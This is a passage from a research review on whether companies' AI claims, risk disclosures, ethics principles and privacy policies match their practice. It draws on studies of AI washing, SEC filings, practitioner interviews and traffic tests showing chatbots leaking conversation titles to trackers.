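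Li found that companies that had talked more about AI over the previous two years had more AI staff. The link disappeared when Li compared each company with its own average. Li attributes the link across companies to lasting characteristics such as size, age and research spending. But the equation already adjusts for size and research spending, so some other lasting difference is probably involved, perhaps a long-standing commitment to AI, which would be useful for a buyer to know about.

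Firms that talked more about AI also had more AI staff, so talk was useful for choosing between firms. But an increase in a firm's talk did not predict an increase in its AI staff. If a buyer's longtime vendor suddenly starts talking much more about AI in its presentations, Li's result gives the buyer little reason to think that the vendor has hired more AI staff. This may not always have been true, since increases in a company's talk did precede increases in its AI staff before 2019. That link weakened considerably afterwards.

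Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found much the same in China, using about 2,300 listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured rhetoric by the density of AI terms in company reports, and raised the score when an image-reading model classified a company's charts as not supporting its text. Charts showing a specific system design or a performance figure counted as support, unlike stock illustrations. They measured action by combining three indicators: the share of patents that had passed a full examination, spending on software and data recorded as assets, and the share of pay going to technical research staff. This index probably captures investment in other technology as well as AI.

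After adjusting for company size, Wen and Guo found that companies that used more rhetoric invested more in the following year. The link was weak, with an increase of one standard deviation in rhetoric predicting an increase of only about 0.05 standard deviations in investment a quarter later. When they compared each company with its own past, they found no link, and among the companies that had the most trouble raising money, more rhetoric preceded slightly less investment.

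Wen and Guo classify 12.4% of their quarterly observations as AI washing, but this figure depends mainly on their cut-offs, so it is a poor estimate of how common the practice is. They flag a company if its rhetoric is in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next year is in the bottom half. If rhetoric and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations would meet both conditions by chance. The 12.4% figure is therefore no sign that companies with a lot of rhetoric invest less than others.

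One of their side results may be more useful to a buyer. Between 2017 and 2021, the companies they flagged for AI had also written more about blockchain and the metaverse than others in their industries, without building related businesses. Buyers can easily find a vendor's old press releases, and a history of following fashions is some reason to doubt its claims about AI.

Evidence on recent spending also supports a link between what companies say and what they do, at least among the largest. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Huiyu Li, not the Li who wrote *AI Washing*), found that growth in capital and research spending among US listed companies came entirely from the largest ones that spoke positively about AI on earnings calls. The result doesn't separate the effect of optimism from the effect of company size.

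### From general talk to reports of use

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, measured how the mix of more and less substantive statements about AI in company filings changed over time. The study covers 33,064 filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, by firms that were in the S&P 500 index at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as "operational" only if it included the company or unit using the AI, the technology, the application, and a statement that the technology was already in use. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would qualify, but a plan to build such a system would not.

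| For every 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages reporting AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share reporting AI in use | 25.8% | 13.5% |

Companies reported AI in use about three times as often as before, but wrote about AI in general more than six times as often. Most of the growth was in general or unclear passages, not in plans or pilots. In 2023 the volume of AI passages rose by more than half while reports of use stayed flat, and those reports rose sharply only in 2024. This is consistent with companies talking first and acting later, as well as with empty talk.

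Karasan compared text with other text, and notes that the results can't show whether the reported systems exist. Still, the definition of an operational passage overlaps with the requirements for an auditable statement, since an auditor could ask to see a reported system, such as one that routes customer requests. The number of times a company mentions AI has become a worse guide to how many such claims it makes.

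The study also gives reason for caution about surveys that rely on a language model, such as the one by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Karasan used a fairly small language model to classify the passages and then had a sample of 1,000 checked. The model had missed more than 40% of the operational passages, and correcting for this raised their overall share from 11.6% to 16.5%.

### Matching AI failures to risk warnings

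Claims about AI use are meant to impress investors, but US securities rules also require listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements, so if penalties make statements informative, these risk disclosures should be informative.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm they were later involved in. They collected 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI in at least one incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security flaws or false information. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on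 samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Most incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, but the researchers had filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents.

They then put each incident into one of four categories. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned of this type of risk in its filings before and after the incident, so the incident is "covered". If only the later filing had contained the warning, the incident would have been "eventually disclosed". If only the earlier one had, it would have been "dropped", and if neither had, "missed".

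| Category | Warning before the incident | Warning afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the event. This share fell as the researchers defined types more broadly. It was 42% when they used seven broad areas of risk and 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm as disclosure.

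Matching by type gives companies credit for general warnings. Microsoft's warning that its algorithms might be flawed, for example, counted as covering the long conversations in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to recheck 94 covered incidents. The main model classified the warning as describing the same kind of system or use in 46 incidents, as a general statement about the company's AI in 43, and as not fitting in five.

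Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, in which AI made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, also in November 2024, neither of Alphabet's filings contained a matching warning. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose system failures more often because a failing product costs them money, while few people can sue over harm to the public. Most warnings about system failures named only the company as the one that would suffer.

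This is discouraging for people affected by vendors' software, though a wrong payslip would count as a system failure and biased screening of job applicants as discrimination. Companies left out just over half of discrimination incidents over the whole period. They have become much more likely to mention such risks since 2024, but a few large companies gave most of the warnings.

Companies that only supplied the AI system had warned of the risk before 58% of their incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both supplied and used it and 24% for those that only used it. These figures exclude warnings added afterwards, so they are not directly comparable with the 67% and 2%. A vendor that builds a payroll assistant on a rented model would count as the assistant's supplier, and the employer that switches it on would count as the user. On these figures, an employer's filings are particularly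 unlikely to warn of risks to its employees.

The gap may be due as much to the particular companies as to their roles. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly crashes involving driver assistance, and probably raises the suppliers' figure. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had warned of the relevant risk before 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies.

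Companies rarely changed their warnings in response to an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved, and companies themselves reported just 33 of the incidents. In 2018, after a researcher found that Microsoft's software assigned more negative emotions to the faces of black basketball players than to those of white players, the company's next quarterly report added nothing to its existing warning about biased data.

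Allmendinger and colleagues looked for earlier warnings from 328 companies that had all been involved in at least one incident, which limits what their results show about prediction. A warning helps predict incidents only if companies whose AI failed gave it more often than companies whose AI did not, and the study had no companies without incidents for comparison.

### When everyone gives the same warning

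Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared the cybersecurity warnings in companies' annual reports with later security incidents. Before October 2011, when the SEC published guidance on disclosing such risks, warnings were associated with later incidents, presumably because the companies that mentioned the risk were those that had reason to worry. Afterwards the mere presence of a warning no longer had a significant association with later incidents. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have led companies to include a warning whatever their exposure.

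AI warnings seem to be going the same way, although the SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI. Among the companies Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the share warning of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers counted 972 times that a company began disclosing a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. ChatGPT's release seems to have prompted AI warnings, as the SEC's guidance had prompted cybersecurity warnings. The share of incidents that companies missed in their disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, an improvement if the aim is to have the risk on record. But a warning that appears in most filings is less useful for telling companies apart.

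Values statements have probably become more alike than securities filings, because they cost less to produce and carry less liability. The principles that de Laat compared were already uniform on fairness.

The cybersecurity research also gives some reason to consider what a statement says, as well as whether a company has one. Li, No and Wang found that longer warnings were associated with later incidents, apparently even after the guidance. In *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (2013), Wang, Kannan and Ulmer used the text of companies' warnings to classify which companies would later have a breach reported in the media, and were right about 77% of the time. If three-quarters of the companies had no breach, always guessing "no breach" would do about as well. Their more interesting finding is that breaches were less likely to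 follow warnings that discussed how the company was reducing the risk.

That result comes closest to the question about vendors, because it links a description of safeguards to what happened later. It supports giving more weight to vendors that explain what they do than to vendors that only state their values. But it comes from listed companies writing under legal liability, mostly or entirely before the 2011 guidance, so a description of bias testing on a marketing page may not predict later events in the same way.

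### What a study of vendors would need

The studies that compare firms' words with their actions leave out most of the companies a software buyer deals with. Li excluded the information and technology industries to study firms that use AI rather than sell it, and Wen and Guo excluded software and IT services. Private companies hold no public earnings calls, and most file nothing with the SEC. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue for reversing the 2012 changes to US law that let even large private firms avoid public reporting, but a payroll vendor with 50 staff would still not have to report.

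The measures also fit this question poorly. A vendor that rents its model may have a good product and test it carefully without employing any AI specialists, and Li's filter discards talk about AI that a company buys from others. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that measures of in-house development and measures of outsourcing can lead to different conclusions about the same firms.

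Incidents would be no better a measure of conduct. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes its 480 incidents as publicly visible failures, not a census. The comparison of 264 vendors' vulnerability policies with recorded incidents had the same problem.

Researchers would therefore have to look for the controls themselves. They could draw vendors at random from product directories or buyers' payment records, so that vendors that publish nothing about responsible AI are as likely to be selected as those with long pages on it. They would save each vendor's published statements on a fixed date and match each statement to a control, such as a fairness claim to a bias test or a promise of human oversight to a review step in the product. Allmendinger and colleagues' method would transfer well to this stage, since they wrote their coding rules in advance and checked the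 language model's coding against a human's.

Auditors would then ask every vendor for the same records, without knowing what it had published. A buyer's questionnaire could not replace these records, because the answers would be further statements by the vendor. The analysis would compare vendors of similar size, and repeat visits would show whether controls were introduced after new statements or merely existed alongside old ones. The analysis should also test its predictions on vendors whose data were not used to develop them. In *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, a more elaborate method of reading corporate AI text fitted the firms used to build it better than simple keywords did, but it predicted no better for other firms.

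Such a study would be large. If 25% of small vendors with a fairness statement test for bias, compared with 15% of those without one, researchers would need to audit about 250 vendors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At two days per audit, that is 1,000 days of work for one control and one size of company.

Refusals would be harder to deal with than cost. A vendor that advertises a bias test it doesn't have has a strong reason to refuse an audit, while a vendor that has no test and never claimed one has less to lose. If the false advertisers refuse, published statements will look more reliable than they are. Researchers could partly correct for this by reporting how many vendors refused, both among those that published statements and among those that didn't. A large purchaser could do better by making the audit a condition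 of every contract, whatever the vendor had published.

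## Studies inside firms: interviews, staff surveys and experiments

An audit can show that a vendor has a bias test, but may not show how the test came about or whether anyone acts on the results. Employees often know, and researchers have been asking them since about 2019. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 such studies and found that awareness of responsible AI has grown, companies have created professional roles for it, and more developers use the tools made for it. Training and organisational support remain poor, and much of the guidance still doesn't fit people's daily work.

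The review covers studies published up to August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Researchers watched people at work in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in two. This literature is therefore good evidence of how firms fail to put a principle into practice, but weak evidence of how often that happens. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which publishes AI principles and developed one of the toolkits they discuss, but most of what they report about companies is unflattering.

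### From a principle to a release

Suppose the payroll vendor has published the principle "our AI is fair" and is about to release its payslip assistant. Before the principle can affect the release, someone has to decide what it means for this product, for example that the assistant must explain deductions as accurately to part-time staff as to full-time staff. That requirement then needs an owner, a named person responsible for it. The owner needs a review point, a stage before launch at which the product team has to show its results. The team needs a tool to produce those results, such as a set of payslip questions with known answers and a program that compares error rates for the two groups.

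If the assistant gets 4% of questions from full-time workers wrong and 11% of those from part-time workers, someone must be able to delay the release. That person also needs a reason to delay it when the sales team has already promised the feature to customers.

Deng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with dedicated staff, a route for raising concerns, and checks built into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions. Each of these matters, because a vendor can have an ethics team, a toolkit and a review meeting and still release the assistant unchanged if nobody at the meeting has the power to stop the release.

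### What has improved

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative, and some discovered bias by accident. In studies since 2023, more practitioners describe established testing procedures, specialist colleagues and routine documentation. In some firms, this documentation now counts towards staff performance targets. Most participants in the early studies did not know of toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which measure how a model's results differ between groups of people. In the recent studies, practitioners use these toolkits and adapt them to their own work.

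Some of this improvement may reflect who took part. Once companies had created responsible-AI jobs, researchers could interview the people who held them, and a fairness specialist will describe more procedures than an ordinary engineer would have in 2019. In one study in the review, Vaast partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, though this change in attitudes may not have changed any product.

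Outside pressure seems to explain much of the progress. Practitioners told researchers that explainability work gained support once customers asked for it, and that companies wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation, even before anyone enforced it. In all four surveys in the review that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Privacy has also had the firmest laws for the longest time, so a vendor's staff may give more attention to its privacy statement than to its other principles.

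### Where the chain breaks

Companies often fail at the first step, working out what a principle requires of a particular product. More than 100 of the 161 studies describe guidance and tools as too abstract for real development work. Deciding what fairness means in practice also involves asking the people affected, and companies seldom consult them for that purpose. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 study that combined a survey of 130 practitioners with 10 interviews, found that companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and compliance, and concluded that this consultation largely fails to serve responsible AI. A payroll vendor following the same pattern would talk to the personnel manager who buys the assistant and perhaps never to the employees who use it.

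Tools fail when staff don't understand them. More than 120 studies found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which doesn't work if other data, such as part-time status, reveal much the same information. Both teams could truthfully tell a buyer that they had used a recognised fairness toolkit.

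The interviews by Ali and colleagues are most informative about the last step, authority. Their interviewees, mostly ethics staff, found colleagues on product teams friendly and willing to help, but senior managers had not given them the authority or resources to carry out their recommendations. Companies organised work around product launches, so a recommendation that threatened a launch date was likely to go unaddressed. They rewarded staff for measurable results linked to revenue, but good ethics work often prevents harms, and prevented harms are hard to count. Ethics staff also relied mainly on persuasion, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed for it.

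Staff who pressed the point could face personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. In an earlier survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that organisations did not implement. Formal review boards could give such recommendations more force, but Deng and colleagues found that they are rare and often lack clear authority.

A buyer would therefore learn more from asking when a vendor's ethics reviewers last delayed a release, and what changed as a result, than from hearing that it has an ethics team. A vendor that can't name a case may have had no problems, or it may have no one with the authority to delay a release.

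### Eleven conditions

Between late 2019 and mid-2020, Kelley interviewed 49 people who worked with AI at 24 financial organisations and asked what had helped their employers put AI principles into practice. *Employee Perceptions of the Effective Adoption of AI Principles* (Kelley, 2022) identifies eleven conditions. Seven were already known from research on general codes of business conduct: communication, management support, training, an ethics officer or committee, a way to report problems, enforcement, and measurement. The other four were technical guidance to accompany the principles, adequate data and systems, an organisational structure that suits the task, and cooperation between disciplines.

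The list is more useful for seeing which conditions were missing. About two thirds of the organisations offered training, but only about a quarter followed up with audits, and about a quarter had a complete inventory of their AI projects. Only three interviewees said their employer measured whether staff followed the principles, and none knew of any reward for following them. Most said they would report deliberate wrongdoing through a whistleblower line, but they knew of no formal way to report an accidental breach, such as a lending model found to treat a group of customers unfairly.

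About a quarter of the organisations had not shared their principles outside the firm, and roughly another quarter had published only a summary. A survey of websites would have missed the first group's principles entirely, which is direct evidence for the earlier point that firms publishing no principles may still have them. A manager at one bank that advertised its principles told Kelley that the advertising was a signal and did not work.

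Kelley ranked the conditions by how many interviewees discussed them, and did not measure whether organisations that met more of them built fairer systems. The list is informed opinion about what ought to help. The interviews were about banks, which are heavily regulated, and took place before generative AI became common in business software.

### What staff report in surveys

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a survey about ethics at work, carried out in August and September 2024. The 414 respondents, most of them AI developers or managers, came from 43 countries and were recruited through a paid research platform and online forums. Of roughly 60 managers who answered, 60% said their company trained staff in AI ethics, 55% said it had an ethics committee and 52% said it regularly audited AI systems for ethics compliance. Of 107 developers,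 about 65% said their company assessed the ethical risks or impact of its products.

These figures are much higher than those from published statements, in which only 28% of large companies reported an AI impact assessment. The samples are too different to compare directly, but the gap would fit with companies doing things they never publish, and also with staff describing their employers generously. The developers' answers partly support the second explanation. When asked about these assessments, one mentioned peer reviews and another described the security team's routine checks before software goes live. An auditor would probably not have accepted either as an ethics assessment.

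The survey asked managers who was responsible for making sure the company followed its principles, and let them choose more than one answer. Of the managers, 64% chose the development team, 64% upper management, 43% an ethics committee, and 43% the legal and compliance team. These answers spread responsibility widely and place much of it on developers, who also have to meet the launch date.

The survey's most relevant evidence on prediction is its analysis of who thinks about ethics at work. Respondents who were more familiar with AI principles considered them more often, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of familiarity. For familiarity with government rules and standards, the figure was about 0.24 points. Years of experience made no significant difference. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the rules drives ethical practice, but a one-time survey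 can't show this. Each person rated both their familiarity and how often they considered the principles in one sitting, and someone who cares about ethics will probably read more about it and also say they consider it more often.

Employees of companies with 100 or more staff were less familiar with the government rules than employees of medium-sized companies. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that large companies leave such matters to policy teams. If so, developers at the firms with the longest responsible-AI pages may know relatively little about what is on them.

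*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, covering 1,000 organisations in 20 industries. It measured organisational arrangements separately from operational ones, meaning what a firm does to its systems. According to Baldwin and colleagues, it found that firms can look readier on paper than they are in practice. Decoupling would produce this pattern. The finding carries some weight because it comes from firms' own answers, and firms have little reason to understate what they do.

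### An experiment with a code of ethics

Interviews and surveys cannot establish that a principle changes behaviour, because companies choose whether to adopt one. In an experiment, researchers can decide who receives it. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that posed ethical choices in software work. They told some participants, but not a control group, to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They observed no effect on the participants' decisions.

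The experiment is good evidence that drawing attention to a code does little by itself. But a sample of 168 could have missed a small effect, and Kelley notes that written scenarios may be too weak a test. She adds that most studies of general business codes do find an effect on behaviour. An employer's code can come with training, a manager who mentions it and a penalty for breaking it. Participants in McNamara's study had none of this support, and they faced no pressure to ignore the code, such as a launch date to meet or a salary to lose.

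A vendor with dozens of product teams could run a stronger test by requiring an outside reviewer's approval for releases from a randomly chosen half of them. The reviewer would have the power to delay those releases. The vendor could then compare how many errors each group fixed before launch and how many complaints followed. This would measure the effect of the reviewer's authority, which is the weak point according to the interviews, and the vendor would already have most of the data.

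### Is there a gap at all?

Much of this research describes a "gap" between principle and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that this term wrongly implies that a company first has a finished principle and then succeeds or fails in applying it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, go further, arguing that people work out what a principle means while they build the product.

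Researchers interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking. People in this field largely share a purpose, so indifference probably doesn't explain their different choices. Two of the interviewees could sign the same privacy principle in good faith, but they applied the idea differently. One's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be exploited. Because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, the chatbot requires no account, does not collect IP addresses, has a quick-exit button and resets after two hours without activity. The other, who investigates trafficking with data from the dark web and other sources, took privacy to mean securing the data already collected and saw no reason for it to hold back an investigation.

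Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear.

| How the concern disappears | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator asked about racial profiling had nothing to add |
| Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said that revenue had to come first |
| People can't act on it, or pass it on | A researcher had no resources to work with a tool's users, and a developer said that ethics was up to whoever applied the technology |
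| It doesn't last in the product | Organisations dropped tools after staff left |

This is a good reason not to treat every mismatch between words and conduct as ethics washing. But it makes published principles less useful to a buyer, because two vendors with identical wording may interpret it in opposite ways, and the buyer could only tell which from the product or its records. The table also leaves much of the original gap unexplained. For example, when a researcher sees a problem but lacks the resources to fix it, that is an ordinary failure of implementation.

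Do-Ngoc and Carmel's most useful point for auditors is that some safeguards consist of leaving something out. One team decided not to collect workers' photographs, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. An auditor working from a list of controls would miss that safeguard. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers record the options they rejected and why, which would give an auditor something to check. Their evidence is thin because it consists of 14 people's accounts of their own work, and only some of those people work in commercial settings.

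### Who takes part

People who agree to talk about AI ethics are unlikely to be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and about a third of those whom Kelley approached agreed. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because frustrated staff may welcome a chance to complain, while staff at a careless firm may have no ethics programme to discuss. Online recruitment brings different problems. Baldwin and colleagues discarded 62 of the 200 complete responses from forums, for reasons that included duplicate answers and text that appeared to come from a language model.

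The firms studied are not typical either. The smallest of the technology and consulting firms in Ali and colleagues' study had about 6,000 staff, and the organisations in Kelley's were also large. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia. Studies of start-ups and small businesses suggest that their staff recognise the need for bias testing but have little time for it while the firm is struggling to survive. A small payroll vendor probably has fewer of the links between principles and products than the firms in most interview studies, although a person who notices a problem there may also have to go through fewer people to reach someone who can delay the release.

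Most of the 161 studies also concern older kinds of machine learning models that companies trained themselves. Many developers now use another company's model. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, about 43% of those with experience of building AI used providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the payroll vendor, these developers control only part of the product. One manager in the survey said of clients, "we cannot control the end usage".

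Renting a model also makes pre-launch review less useful. If a vendor tests its assistant and then switches to a newer model, the earlier results no longer describe the product. The vendor would have to repeat the tests at every switch, and someone would need the authority to postpone the switch if the results got worse. Deng and colleagues found that AI supply chains had received relatively little attention, so there is little evidence on how many vendors do this.

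## Tests of products against their own policies and data promises

Outsiders can check some of a vendor's promises without its cooperation, because users can watch the data that software sends over networks. Promises about data suit such tests best, since data either leaves the user's device or does not. Testers have much less to look for when they check principles. *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared four leading chatbots with the principles their makers advocate and reported significant gaps. But apart from tests of hiring tools for bias, most researchers who test AI products against published statements have used privacy policies.

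### Turning a sentence into an event

Suppose the payroll vendor writes in its policy, "We do not share your conversations with advertisers." A tester first defines a breach as any message from an employee's browser to an advertising company's computer that contains the text or title of a conversation. The tester then sets up a fictitious employee, asks the assistant a question containing a phrase nobody else would type, and records everything the browser sends. Browsers compress and encode much of this traffic, so the tester decodes it before searching for the phrase. If the phrase appears in even one message to an advertising company, the vendor has broken its promise.

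Vendors also collect data that their policies neither disclose nor rule out, so researchers label each instance of collection by how well the policy covers it. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) used five labels in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, a study of ChatGPT add-ons.

| Label | What the developer wrote | What the add-on collected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | It collects a timestamp for each request | The end time of the user's query |
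| Vague | It collects data about how people use its services | A script the user wants written |
| Omitted | It collects only a name and mailing address | The user's email address |
| Ambiguous | It does not actively collect personal data, but uses personal data to improve the service | The kind of goods the user is shopping for |
| Incorrect | It does not collect customers' personal information | The user's level of fitness |

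Assigning the labels requires judgement. For example, Wu and colleagues count it as an omission when a developer claims to collect "only" a name and mailing address but also collects an email address, though this is arguably a contradiction. When several sentences in a policy concerned the same data, they kept the label most favourable to the developer, so a developer that denied collecting personal information in one sentence and mentioned "user data" in another could be labelled "vague".

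### Add-ons to ChatGPT in 2024

Wu and colleagues studied GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by writing instructions. Some GPTs have "Actions", which send information from the conversation to an outside service, such as a recipe database. OpenAI required developers to describe each piece of data an Action takes and to link to a privacy policy, so the researchers could compare the two without running the Actions. In May 2024 they collected about 119,000 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them. A language model sorted the descriptions into 145 types of data and then looked for each type in the Action's privacy policy.

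Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered all the data they collected. Wu and colleagues call these disclosures clear in their summary, but their detailed results include vague ones. Nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of the data they collected.

The 5.8% is probably too low. When people checked the program's work on 625 items of data, it had caught 99% of the undisclosed ones, but 13% of the items it flagged as undisclosed were in the policy. Together with its overall accuracy of 87%, these rates imply that developers had properly disclosed about 150 of the 625 items, and that the program wrongly flagged roughly half of those. One wrongly flagged item was enough to fail an Action. The rates also imply that developers had failed to disclose about three quarters of the items, so the finding of widespread omission stands.

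Carelessness seems to explain much of it. Of the policies that developers had reused several times, a third belonged to other companies, such as Google, whose services the Action relied on. Another 27% were empty, 5% were OpenAI's own privacy policy, and nearly 4% were an invisible one-pixel image used for tracking. Some developers had left OpenAI's sample Actions in their finished GPTs, so Wu and colleagues suspected that many were not experienced programmers. The results may apply more to hobbyists than to software companies with lawyers.

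Two other papers examined the same kind of add-on with data from around the same time. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs and found that only 15% of the relevant policies fully disclosed the personal information the GPTs could send out. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) reported that 1,688 of 5,767 Actions, or 29.27%, "over-collect" sensitive data.

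Hou and colleagues used "over-collect" for Actions that collected data types not declared in privacy policies, and did not measure whether the Actions needed the data. Their list of 32 sensitive types was broad, and the two most common types in their results were documents and the user's country. A weather Action that asked for a country could therefore count as over-collecting if no policy mentioned it. Only three Actions took credit card numbers, and two took health records.

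Between 29% and 94% of add-ons collected data without disclosing it, depending on the study. Hou and colleagues looked for 32 types of data, while Wu and colleagues looked for 145 and failed an Action if its policy missed any of them. Such a percentage means little to a buyer who doesn't know how many types of data the researchers looked for or how they treated vague wording.

These figures predate ChatGPT Apps, a newer kind of add-on that OpenAI reviews before publication. According to *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), the number of these apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by the beginning of May 2026. Like many add-ons for AI agents, they run on MCP servers, programs that give an AI system access to outside tools and data. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined the code of 10,655 such servers, tracing whether private data, such as a stored password, could reach a log or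 an outgoing message. This method can find leaks before they happen, but it shows only what the code permits, and it does not involve checking the code against the developer's promises.

### What assistants sent in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have mostly run the products and recorded what they send. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular AI browser extensions, which summarise web pages and answer questions about them. They used each extension on 20 websites, half of them private pages that required a login, and asked it to summarise the page and answer a follow-up question. A program between the browser and the internet decrypted and recorded the traffic.

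The browser extension Merlin collected what the researchers typed into forms, including a social security number entered on a US tax authority page, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Its developer had disclosed in the Chrome extension store that Merlin collects personal information and location, but not the content of websites. The social security number is arguably personal information, so a tester using Wu and colleagues' labels would call that disclosure vague. Merlin also collected a medical record from a university health portal, which is much harder to classify as either personal information or location.

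Perplexity, an AI search company, declared that its extension collected no data. But the extension produced its answers on the company's servers, so users' questions must have reached them. Whether Perplexity broke its promise depends on whether "collect" covers data that a company processes without keeping it. A buyer should ask a vendor to define that word before relying on it.

In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues reported in *Tracking Conversations* that they had sent the same question, "pregnancy test near me", to 20 chatbots. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on users' screens so that a site's owner can replay it.

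All 20 companies disclosed in their policies that they might collect or use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, so it is hard for any of them to fail a test that accepts vague disclosure. At least 11 fail if a policy has to name the recipients, including the three with the most serious leaks. Eight did not name the outside companies that the researchers saw receiving data, and the makers of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Clarity. A partial list can mislead a reader more than no list, because it looks complete.

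Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode that protected users better than its published description suggested. The makers described the mode mainly in terms of storage, training and personalisation, but Jazlan and colleagues found that in this mode none of the seven sent conversation content or identifying information to outside companies.

### How a sincere policy goes wrong

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) worked out how such leaks occur by testing 42 platforms in May 2026, including the writing tools Writesonic and QuillBot, the research assistant SciSpace and four legal assistants. They typed set questions into each platform, noted the title it gave the conversation, and searched its outgoing traffic for the questions and the title. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to companies that track web users, and nine of those also sent users'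 exact words.

In most cases the cause was the small programs that websites routinely install from companies such as Google and Meta to count visitors and measure advertising. These programs read the title of each page, which on a shoe shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and writes a title that summarises the user's question, so the programs send that summary to those companies. You.com also put the whole question in the page's address, which Google's advertising program reads too.

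Several platforms had promised not to sell user data or share it for targeted advertising, yet advertising and analytics programs on their sites collected information about conversations. Bekos and colleagues suggest that companies may not fully account for what these outside programs collect. Such decoupling need not be cynical, since a lawyer can write the promise in good faith while a marketing team installs a standard program that breaks it, and neither may know what the other has done.

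The payroll vendor could make the same mistake. If its assistant titled a page "Why was my sick pay reduced?", a visitor-counting program could send that title to an advertising company along with an identifier for the employee. On each of eight of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or questions, the same outside company received both the conversation information and the user's email address. Sometimes the address was scrambled, but the formula always gives the same result for the same address, so the recipient could still match it with other records.

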